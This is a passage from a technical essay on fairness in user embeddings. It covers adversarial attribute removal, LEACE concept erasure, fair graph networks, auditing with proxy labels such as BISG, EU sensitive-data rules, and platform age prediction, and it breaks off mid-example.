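Elazar and Goldberg had already found that an adversary's failure to predict an attribute is weak evidence that other probes will fail. They trained encoders on tweets for two tasks unrelated to demographics, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing any demographic attribute would be right half the time. After adversarial training, they froze each encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary.

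| Task and hidden attribute | New probe, ordinary training | New probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries ended at about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, but the new probes did better. A likely reason is that an adversary has to learn from embeddings that keep changing, while a new probe is trained on a fixed set. Adversarial training reduced the new probes' advantage over guessing by 59% in the best case and 16% in the worst. Race was slightly easier to recover from tweets that the encoder had never seen (59.7% accuracy instead of 56.0%).

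Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. The race labels came from a model that used the tweets' words and locations, so the results for race partly measure dialect.

FairGNN applies adversarial training to graph neural networks. It adds another network that estimates the group attribute, which gives the adversary more examples to learn from (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*). This helps when few users have disclosed their group, but the adversary also learns from any mistakes in the estimates.

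Message passing makes hiding an attribute harder because it can turn a harmless input into a proxy. Wang and colleagues studied 1,000 clients of a German bank, linked by the similarity of their accounts. Some inputs that had little correlation with gender became strongly correlated with it after the network averaged them over neighbours. Without correction, a network that predicted credit risk had a gap of 25.2 percentage points between the true positive rates for women and men. Removing the four inputs most correlated with gender before message passing reduced the gap to 9.6 points. Removing the four most correlated with gender after message passing reduced it to 6.9 points. Their method, FairVGNN, learns which inputs to remove and limits the network's weights on them.

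### Erasing an attribute from finished embeddings

Concept erasure doesn't require retraining the encoder, so a company can apply it to embeddings it has bought or already stored. The standard method is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023) by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues. It makes the average embedding the same in every group. A linear score, such as w · u + b, then also has the same average in every group, because a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. Logistic regression trained to predict the group from these embeddings can do no better than giving everyone the same probability.

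Many edits would equalise the averages. LEACE is the linear edit that moves the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the embeddings so that all directions have the same variance and no correlation, deletes the direction that separates the group averages, and reverses the rescaling. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write this as

u′ = u − C^½ P C^−½ (u − μ)

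where μ is the average embedding, C is the covariance matrix (the variances of the numbers in the embedding and how they vary together), and P picks out the direction to delete. With two groups whose averages differ by d, this becomes

u′ = u − s(u) d, with s(u) = d · C⁻¹(u − μ) / (d · C⁻¹d)

On average, the score s(u) is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting s(u) times d removes the whole difference.

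In the earlier two-group example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B have the target trait. Suppose each group has 50 members and each person's embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for people with the trait and −1 for others. The second is 1 in group A and −1 in group B.

| | People | Original embedding | After LEACE | After erasure within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the trait | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
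| Group A, without it | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Group B, with the trait | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Group B, without it | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

The group averages are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1), so d is (1.2, 2), and s(u) is half the second number. LEACE therefore subtracts (0.6, 1) from every embedding in group A and adds it to every embedding in group B, so both groups average (0, 0). Deleting only the second number would not equalise the averages, because the first number's average also differs between the groups. Removing each embedding's component along d, without the rescaling, would equalise them, but the average squared change would be 1.53 instead of 1.36.

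Group membership can still be recovered when the two groups have equal averages. Members of group A are now at 0.4 or −1.6, and members of group B are at 1.6 or −0.4. A nonlinear probe can learn these four positions and identify everyone's group. Even a threshold at zero classifies 80 of the 100 people correctly, because it separates people with the trait from those without it, and the trait is more common in group A. Logistic regression would not find this threshold.

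Real embeddings behave similarly. He and colleagues applied LEACE to image embeddings of faces and tried to predict attributes such as smiling. Linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the erasure, as the mathematics guarantees, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images. Small neural networks reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90 on the new images.

### When the attribute and the task are associated

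An embedding can reveal a person's group in two ways. In the example, most people with the trait belong to group A, so an embedding that reveals the trait also gives a clue to the group. He et al. call this imputation. An embedding may also distinguish the groups among people with the trait, or among people without it, which they call conditional leakage.

Imputation needs no embedding, only the trait and its frequency in each group. Let β be the share of one group with the trait minus the share of the other. The highest AUC that anyone can reach by guessing the group from the trait is

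½ + |β| / 2

In the example, β is 0.6 and this ceiling is 0.8. In the Wikidata graph from *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, 77% of the men and 21% of the women with both labels are politicians, so knowing only whether someone is a politician predicts gender with an AUC of 0.78. A service that publishes accurate predictions of the trait can't prevent this inference.

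He and colleagues proved that a service has to choose between two kinds of erasure. Erasure across the whole population requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups. Erasure within each class requires this separately among people with the trait and among people without it. Suppose that a score meets the within-class requirement, with an average of g₁ for people with the trait and g₀ for the rest. The average is then g₀ + 0.8(g₁ − g₀) in group A and g₀ + 0.2(g₁ − g₀) in group B. The difference is

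β (g₁ − g₀)

Erasure across the population requires this to be zero. If β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates people with the trait from people without it. So when the trait and the attribute are associated, no embedding can satisfy both requirements and keep a linear signal for the task. The argument parallels the conflict between statistical parity and equal error rates. It also holds for methods that remove nonlinear information. If an embedding contains no information about the group on its own but still helps predict the trait, it must contain some once the trait is known.

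Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the difference between the groups within each class and keeps the difference that comes from the trait. It uses the same formula as LEACE, but P now picks out up to two directions, one for each class. In the last column of the example, the second number only repeats information from the first. People with the same trait have the same embedding whatever their group, so an attacker can't exceed the imputation ceiling of 0.8. Fitting the method requires people whose trait and group are both known, but it can then be applied to people for whom neither is known.

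The tests used images of faces and chests, not user embeddings, so the size of the effects in behavioural data is unknown. The most realistic test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Tubes appeared mostly in images of collapsed lungs, with a β of 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

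| AUC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embedding reveals less about the tube (0.804) than the diagnosis does (0.886), so an ordinary audit would pass the embedding. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771. The conditional method left about the same leakage but avoided 76% of LEACE's damage to the linear classifier. Neither method stopped nonlinear attacks.

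Across 85 pairs of face attributes, the conditional method preserved more accuracy only for strongly associated pairs. Its average advantage over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the chest data, only about 100 of the images used to fit the erasure showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate the erased direction well.

When everyone's group is known, each group's average can be subtracted from its members' embeddings. *LEACE* derives this as the smallest possible edit for that situation, but it can make leakage worse. Suppose the embeddings in the example contained only the first number, so that they revealed nothing beyond the trait. The subtraction would move people with the trait to 0.4 in group A and 1.6 in group B, so their embeddings would now reveal their group. He and colleagues observed this increase in leakage in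 the chest images. Within a diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube was 0.07 to 0.14 higher after the subtraction than on the original embeddings, depending on the image model.

### When the attribute is the target

A company can't predict a trait after erasing it from the embeddings, so it can't make a gender predictor fairer to women by erasing gender. The trait and the erased attribute are the same in this case, so β is 1. Conditional erasure doesn't help either, because each class contains only one gender. The company could still erase age before predicting gender, or change the threshold or the training data.

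Removing one trait from embeddings also makes it much harder to predict any trait that nearly coincides with it. Sometimes the purpose is to prevent prediction, as when a shop erases pregnancy from its embeddings. The shop would need to test the result with nonlinear probes and accept that traits it keeps, such as being newly married, may still help predict pregnancy.

### Whether removal makes errors fairer

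Elazar and Goldberg proved that in balanced data, where the groups have the same base rate, completely hiding an attribute guarantees statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. When base rates differ, erasing the attribute across the population moves predictions towards statistical parity and can make error rates less equal.

Suppose the first number in the two-group example is normally distributed around the values in the table, with a standard deviation of 1, and a predictor predicts the trait for everyone whose first number is above zero. LEACE still moves the groups by the same amounts.

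| | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number of the original embedding | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| After LEACE | 66% | 95% | 5% | 34% |

The original predictor satisfies equalised odds. After erasure, it gives the label to 54% of group A and 46% of group B, which is close to statistical parity, but it misses a third of the people in group A who have the trait. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.79, which is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error under statistical parity. Erasure within each class would leave the error rates unchanged.

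The chest images show the same effect. He and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier distinguished images of collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. LEACE lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.61 for patients with a tube, and from 0.89 to 0.81 for patients without one. The conditional method lowered it to 0.89 and 0.85, respectively.

Erasure can also narrow gaps in error rates. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased sex, race and age together from embeddings of American chest X-rays and trained small neural networks to diagnose patients from them. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients that a network labels healthy, and compared each group with the largest one.

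| Gap in underdiagnosis, percentage points | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients compared with White patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The improvement was clearest for patients under 40, and it appeared with both image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. The result for race is inconclusive because the confidence interval for the change included zero. For patients aged 80 and over, erasure reversed the gap on BiomedCLIP. Before erasure, networks missed illness in these patients 2.7 points less often than in the largest age group, and afterwards they missed it 3.5 points more often. All of these figures are based on three repeated runs. It is also unclear from the gaps alone whether networks missed illness less often in young patients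 or more often in the others, which would be levelling down.

The gaps narrowed even though much of the demographic information remained. A nonlinear probe could still predict sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUC of 0.994. For age, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.56 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.85 to 0.69 on RAD-DINO. The gap for young patients also shrank more on BiomedCLIP, which lost more information about age, but with only two models this may be a coincidence. Erasure did not protect against a different privacy attack, which determines whether a patient's images were in the training data.

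Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods for graph networks on seven datasets in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*. The table gives their results for FairGNN and an ordinary graph network. FairGNN ran out of memory on the seventh dataset, a graph of about 130,000 researchers.

| Prediction and group attribute | AUC, ordinary | AUC, FairGNN | Gap in statistical parity, ordinary | Gap in statistical parity, FairGNN |
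|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work, by region (Pokec-z) | 0.642 | 0.695 | 10.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Field of work, by region (Pokec-n) | 0.671 | 0.685 | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| Research field, by continent | 0.820 | 0.862 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Bail decisions, by race | 0.846 | 0.929 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Credit default, by age | 0.626 | 0.567 | 20.6 | 2.5 |
| Credit risk, by gender (German bank) | 0.674 | 0.529 | 32.4 | 14.2 |

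FairGNN narrowed the gap on all six datasets and had a higher AUC on four. On the German data, it ranked people little better than chance. These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Purificato found a gap of only 0.4 points for an ordinary network on Pokec-z, where Dong and colleagues found 10.4. Wang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.674 and a gap of 3.5 points for FairGNN on the German data.

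Wang and colleagues also measured the gap in true positive rates, for three types of network on three datasets. FairGNN reduced the gap in eight of the nine cases, but by very different amounts. It fell from 25.2 points to 3.4 in one test on the German data, and from 10.6 to 10.4 in one on credit default. In the remaining case it rose from 0.8 to 1.7. The large improvement on the German data may not mean much, because FairGNN seems to have given nearly everyone the same label. About 70% of the German bank's clients are good risks, so labelling everyone a good risk would give an accuracy of 70% and an F1 score of 82%. FairGNN's accuracy was 69.7% and its F1 score 82.0%.

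No method that Dong and colleagues tested did well on every measure of fairness. FairWalk and CrossWalk build embeddings from random walks through the graph, and steer the walks across group boundaries. They had the smallest gaps in statistical parity and equal opportunity overall, but FairGNN kept accuracy more similar across groups. In the newer benchmark on Wikidata and similar graphs, methods that remove links or people from the data before training improved fairness more often than methods that change the training itself, such as FairGNN.

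## Checking fairness when group membership is unknown

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and most services don't know. American lenders can't require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, though they may ask them to volunteer it. Many platforms choose not to ask for demographic details when people open an account. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, cite evidence that fewer than 30% of users voluntarily disclose them.

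Auditors who don't know people's true groups often use proxy labels, which are guesses at each person's group. For example, to check whether an age predictor is wrong more often for Black users than for White users, an auditor may use a second predictor to guess each user's race. The second predictor may also be wrong more often for one group than for the other. Checking this is circular, because it requires the true race labels that the auditor lacks. The auditor can avoid this problem only by learning the true group of at least some people or by making an assumption about the second predictor's errors.

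### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The best-known source of proxy labels in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), developed at the RAND Corporation. It combines two sets of census figures, the racial mix of people with each surname and the places where members of each racial group live:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

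Suppose a customer named Porter lives in a certain neighbourhood. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Porter | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Residents of the area per 100,000 members of the group nationwide | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Product | 60 | 210 | 10 |
| Probability (product divided by the total, 280) | 21% | 75% | 4% |

The surname alone suggests that the customer is White, but the address makes them three and a half times as likely to be Black as White. In an area where the second row was 3, 1 and 2, someone named Porter would have an 80% probability of being White, so the method would usually mislabel the Black Porters who live there. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Wang and Singh (2025) point out in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms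 to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* that BISG works poorly for people who took a new surname after marrying someone of another race.

Auditors usually turn the predicted probabilities of group membership into labels with a threshold. A customer whose probability of being Black is between 50% and 80% counts as Black under a 50% threshold, but gets no label under an 80% threshold and drops out of the audit.

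The US consumer finance regulator used BISG's guesses in a discrimination case that cost a car lender $98 million. Researchers then found that the method seemed to exaggerate racial gaps, but nobody knew why. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained how the errors arise.

### Errors that shrink a gap

In the simplest case, a proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome that the auditor is measuring. Suppose a predictor gives the label "25 to 34" to 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor has only proxy labels for the groups. Of the people labelled A, 80% are really in A, and of those labelled B, 90% are really in B. These shares are the proxy's predictive values. If mislabelled people have the same outcomes as the rest of their true group, the auditor will measure

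- 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38% for people labelled A
- 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 30% = 31% for people labelled B

The gap has shrunk to 7 points. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (predictive value for A + predictive value for B − 1)

An auditor who knows the predictive values can divide the measured gap of 7 by 0.7 to recover the true gap of 10. This corrects the bias but also makes the margin of error 43% wider.

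Predictive values depend on the sizes of the groups. If a proxy correctly classifies 80% of group A and 90% of group B, a 10-point gap appears as 7.1 points when the groups are equally large, but as 4.5 points when A makes up a tenth of the population. An auditor therefore can't use predictive values from a study of a different population. For a gap in recall, the auditor also needs values calculated among people who have the target trait.

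### Errors that follow the outcome

The formula fails if a proxy's mistakes are related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the low-income one has 30 of A and 70 of B. The proxy uses only the address, so it labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood A and everyone in the low-income one B. The table shows how this proxy would affect an audit of two lending policies.

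| | Lending by income only | Lending that favours B among neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the high-income area (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 70%, 80% |
| Approved in the low-income area (A, B) | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% |
| True gap between A and B | 40 points | 10 points |
| Gap measured with proxy labels | 100 points | 46 points |
| Gap measured with probabilities | 40 points | 18 points |

Both predictive values are 0.7, so the formula for unrelated errors would give gaps of 16 and 4 points. The measured gaps are much larger because income affects both the loan decision and the proxy. The proxy mistakes high-income members of B for members of A, so their approvals count towards A's rate.

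Errors in inferred group labels can also hide a gap. Suppose that 100 members of group A and 1,000 members of group B have the target trait, and a trait predictor finds 80% of those in B. In A, it finds 80% of the 70 people whose behaviour is typical of their group, but only 40% of the other 30, so its recall for A is 68%. An auditor infers group membership from the same behaviour, using a proxy that labels the 70 typical people correctly and puts the other 30 in B. Measured recall is then 80% for A and 79% for B. The audit puts A one point ahead when it is actually 12 points behind, although every A label and 97% of the B labels are correct. This pattern is plausible for user embeddings, because both the trait predictor and the proxy may misclassify people who behave unlike most of their group.

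The last row of the lending table shows an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose. The auditor counts each person partly in every group instead of assigning a single label, so someone in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. The estimate is wrong only if the groups have different outcomes among people with the same proxy value. They don't under the first policy, so the estimate is exact. Under the second, members of B do better than members of A in the same neighbourhood, and the estimate is too high.

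The method therefore suits predictors that use only an embedding. Such a predictor gives two people with identical embeddings the same label, whatever their groups. An auditor who estimates group probabilities from the same embeddings can then measure statistical parity without this error, provided the probabilities are accurate. For recall, the probabilities must be accurate among people with the target trait. Learning such probabilities still requires a sample of people whose true group is known.

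Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public records omit surnames, so they used the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. For example, they gave every applicant in one Alabama tract an 86% probability of being White and a 10% probability of being Black.

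Proxy labels exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because the proxy often missed Black and Hispanic applicants living outside areas where their own group predominated, who had higher approval rates than those living in such areas. Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50% to 90% exaggerated the gaps further and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Using probabilities instead of labels understated the gaps, because in most tracts lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

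The true gaps therefore lay between the two estimates, but an auditor can't rely on this. Under the second lending policy, both estimates are too high. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants in the mortgage data, proxy labels could overstate or understate the gap, depending on the threshold.

### Auditing who sees an advertisement

Outside auditors of advertising platforms also can't tell who saw each advertisement, because platforms report only totals. The standard method is to run two advertisements at the same time for the same audience. If a platform shows a job advertisement to relatively fewer Black users than a neutral advertisement, differences in who was online can't explain the gap. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what happens when the auditor has to build the audience from BISG labels.

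One study measured BISG's errors on 100,000 voters from North Carolina, where public records include race. With a threshold of 50%, about half of the people labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. The study then simulated audits with these error rates. Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to Black users 20% less often than normal and to White users 20% more often. With true labels, Black users would make up 40% of its viewers, compared with 50% for a neutral advertisement. With BISG labels, the measured difference would be about 3 percentage points instead of 10.

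In an audience of 10,000, about 650 people would see each advertisement, so chance could easily explain a 3-point difference. The simulated audits missed skews of roughly 8% to 26% that true labels would have revealed. Larger audiences and stricter thresholds narrowed this range. The researchers also developed a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate how many Black and White users actually saw each advertisement. With this correction, the audits detected the skews they had missed.

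That success is probably overstated. The correction enlarges chance differences along with real ones, but the significance test treats the corrected counts as direct observations. An auditor using this method would probably find skew too often where none exists. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the average error and leave its variability to future work.

Imana and colleagues also prove that label errors can only make skew look smaller, but the proof assumes that the platform's decisions depend on people's true race and are unrelated to BISG's mistakes. The mortgage data violated a similar assumption and gave the opposite result. Imana and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of Meta, which settled a discrimination case with the US government in 2022. Meta now uses BISG to measure the racial mix of an advertisement's audience, but it chooses that audience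 with user embeddings, which reflect far more of people's behaviour. However, those embeddings may also encode neighbourhood or income, in which case BISG's errors would be related to who sees the advertisement.

### Correcting a predictor with guessed labels

A company may also want to use proxy labels to make a predictor fairer. Wang and Singh tested how well six correction methods work when these labels contain errors. They predicted reoffending among 7,214 defendants, credit card default among 30,000 clients, and the party of 736 American politicians from their tweets. The group attribute was race for the defendants and gender for the clients and politicians. For the defendants and clients, they changed the true group labels to create 11 levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%. For the politicians, they used three existing models that guess gender from social media.

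Fairness was measured as the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 is ideal and 0.8 or higher satisfies the four-fifths rule. Without correction, the ratio for the politicians was 0.52. The table shows the results using true gender and using guessed gender, which was correct for 83% of the men and 68% of the women.

| Method | What it changes | True gender | Guessed gender |
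|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Which examples the model trains on | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Reweighting | How much each training example counts | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Disparate impact remover | Inputs, to make the groups' values similar | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training, to hide gender from an adversary | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Training, to satisfy a fairness constraint | 0.89 | 0.73 |
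| Threshold optimiser | The threshold for each group | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Guessed labels preserved about half of the improvement. Every method met the four-fifths rule with true gender but not with guessed gender. Party prediction accuracy hardly changed in either case.

Across the three datasets, Wang and Singh found the threshold optimiser and resampling most sensitive to label errors, and the disparate impact remover least sensitive. Among the politicians, exponentiated gradient reduction was slightly less sensitive than the remover, but the test set included only about 147 politicians, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

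In the simulations, the threshold optimiser and the disparate impact remover worked as well with labels that were always wrong as with perfect ones. If every woman is labelled "man" and every man "woman", the labels still separate the two groups, which is all these methods require. Both methods worked worst at around 50% accuracy, where the labels contain no information. Reweighting behaved differently because it raises the weight of a particular group, which is the wrong group when the labels are reversed.

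Wang and Singh recommend using guessed labels only if they are at least 75% accurate. The threshold should be for balanced accuracy, since labeling everyone White would have been 79% accurate in the survey of Twitter users described earlier. The recommendation may also be too optimistic, because the simulated errors were sometimes more common in one group than in the other but were never related to the outcome. Errors that are related to the outcome distort audits most.

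### Few labels or none

If only some users have disclosed their group, another network can estimate the rest, as in FairGNN. FairGLite, a method from Wang, Yin and colleagues, uses such estimates as proxy labels. It then multiplies the numbers in each user's embedding by weights learned to bring the groups closer together while preserving the information needed for the main prediction and the pattern of links. Users with more certain proxy labels count more towards the fairness requirement.

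This depends on who discloses their group. If 30% of men and 10% of women state their gender on a service with equal numbers of both, three quarters of the labelled sample are men. The researchers note that members of disadvantaged groups may withhold this information because they fear discrimination. Giving more weight to confident guesses limits the harm from wrong labels, but the most confident guesses are probably about people who are typical of their group. The method would then give the least protection to atypical people, whom predictors already tend to misjudge. The researchers prove that similar embeddings limit the gap in statistical parity, but the method protects the real groups only as far as the proxy labels match them.

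Some methods use no group labels. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's weights. In seven artificial graphs, the average gradients of misclassified people differed more between two groups when the model's predictions were less fair, with a correlation of 0.93. The method first trains a model to exaggerate any bias, then uses the gradients to decide which examples should count more in a second round of training.

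The approach assumes that group membership can be inferred from gradients. The two groups' gradients barely overlapped for clients of a German bank, but they overlapped completely for users of the social network Pokec-z. A company without group labels can't tell how much the groups' gradients overlap in its own data.

No method can fully make up for missing group labels. Suppose 50 women and 50 men have a trait, and a predictor misses 40 of these 100 people. The 40 could be 20 women and 20 men, or all women. Without gender labels, the data may look the same in both cases, so any conclusion about how often the predictor misses women depends on an assumption about how gender relates to the rest of the data.

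Another family of methods improves predictions for the people with the largest errors, without specifying a group. This helps a disadvantaged group only if its members are among those people. It can also make a model concentrate on mislabelled examples. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in one of the main versions.

### What the labels leave out

A proxy for group membership can only reproduce the categories it was built with, even if it makes no errors. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) compare three sources of group labels. Self-reported labels are usually the most accurate but leave many gaps. Labels that other people assign from photographs or text fill those gaps, but they cost more and contain more mistakes. Statistical guesses cost little and cover everyone, but they carry the greatest risk of error.

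The sources may also measure different things, since the race that someone ticks on a form can differ from the race that strangers perceive. Perceived race is the relevant attribute if hosts on a rental site reject guests because of their names and photographs, and Airbnb had people label it for this reason. Self-described race is probably more relevant when testing whether an embedding works equally well for communities with different habits. An audit that uses the wrong attribute can miss discrimination even if every label is correct.

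BISG has six census categories, one of which combines Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. As with merged age bands, an audit can't reveal a problem that affects only one of the combined groups. Binary gender labels leave out non-binary people, and a system that infers gender from appearance or behaviour often mislabels transgender people. Some people's identities change over time, so Andrus and Villeneuve recommend letting users update their answers.

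### Whether to collect the data

The reason to ask people directly about their group membership is that discrimination is hard to find otherwise. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and localities left race out of their records, which obscured how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities. Companies may have reasons not to look for discrimination, because finding it without a plan to fix it can expose them to lawsuits.

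Collecting demographic data to check fairness can hurt the people it is meant to help. Governments can demand the records, other companies can buy them, and their owner can find new uses for them. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it. Communities already under close surveillance have good reason to distrust another request for data. Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that comparing groups can make a difference between them look natural when it comes from how others treat them.

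They ask for a clear and limited purpose, strong security, and a say for the affected communities in what counts as unfair, but they don't conclude that companies should never collect demographic data. Using proxy labels doesn't avoid the ethical problem, because the company still creates a sensitive record about each person without asking. A modest sample of volunteers who report their own demographic traits is often a better choice. It can support a direct audit of the larger groups and show whether a proxy's errors are related to the outcome, although volunteers may differ from other users.

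### European rules on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and gender aren't on the list, so testing for differences between women and men falls under the ordinary rules for personal data.

The original AI Act of 2024 let companies that develop high-risk AI systems use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A typical advertising predictor wouldn't qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article also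 covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of all other AI systems and models.

For these additional companies, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Every company that relies on the article must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
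- The company limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

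In January 2026, the European data protection authorities asked that such data still be used only where strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

Some of the conditions make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a company from giving the data to an outside auditor under this article. Because the company must delete the data, it may have to collect labels again to check whether a bias has returned. Guessing ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the rules, since the guess is itself information about a person's ethnicity.

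Article 4a also doesn't require the newly covered companies to test for bias. It now allows an advertising company whose predictor isn't high-risk, for example, to collect ethnicity data and check whether the predictor makes more errors for one group, but the company can choose not to under this article.

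## Age prediction on online platforms

An advertising company that gets someone's age wrong usually just shows them an irrelevant advertisement. On ChatGPT, Instagram, YouTube or Discord, the same mistake can restrict an adult's account or leave a child without protection.

The games platform Roblox reuses its user embeddings to predict age. According to Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026), its engineers take the embeddings that predict what a user will do next and train them further to predict broad age bands. Small neural networks then convert them into a probability for each band. Separate models make the same prediction from a user's contacts, playing habits, account history and language, and a final model combines all the probabilities. Roblox compares the result with the age estimated from an earlier face scan, because someone may pass the scan and then hand the account to a younger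 sibling.

### Signals and restrictions

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Discord list some of the signals they use but don't explain how their models represent users, so it isn't clear which of them use embeddings. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) mentions account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about.

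To estimate a user's age, Google may consider how long they have had an account, what they do with it and whether it includes a payment method. In the United States, its model also uses searches and the categories of YouTube videos watched, according to Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* lists similar account signals and the types of server (community) a user has joined, but rules out reading messages.

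Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes how the company searches posts, comments and profiles for birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades, and photos and videos for visual signs of age. An older classifier, which Meta (2022) introduced to separate teenagers from adults, uses signals such as when someone opened their account and what content they interact with.

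| Service | What happens to an account judged to be a minor's | How an adult can prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Less graphic violence, sexual role play and content about extreme dieting; no advertisements | Selfie or identity document, depending on the country |
| Instagram and Facebook | Under 13: deactivation. Teenagers: limits on contacts and content | Identity document or facial age estimate |
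| Google | Filtered search results and no personalised advertisements on Search and YouTube | Credit card or identity document, with more options in some regions |
| Discord | No age-restricted content or communities, and fixed safety settings | Options include a credit card, face scan, identity document or age range from an app store |

For American accounts, 9to5Google reports that Google also blocks adult apps and turns off the location history in Maps.

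An adult can face restrictions even if no model has labelled them a minor. OpenAI applies the teenage version when it isn't confident about someone's age, and Google applies safer settings until it can confirm that a user is old enough. When Discord introduced automatic age groups in September 2026, it created a third category, "unconfirmed", for accounts with too little information, and these users can't see age-restricted content either. An auditor who counted only the adults labelled as minors would therefore miss some of the adults the system restricts.

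### A threshold and two kinds of error

Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 users who are minors. Its model gives each user a score that rises as their behaviour looks younger. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for adults and 3 for minors. The service restricts everyone who scores above 2.

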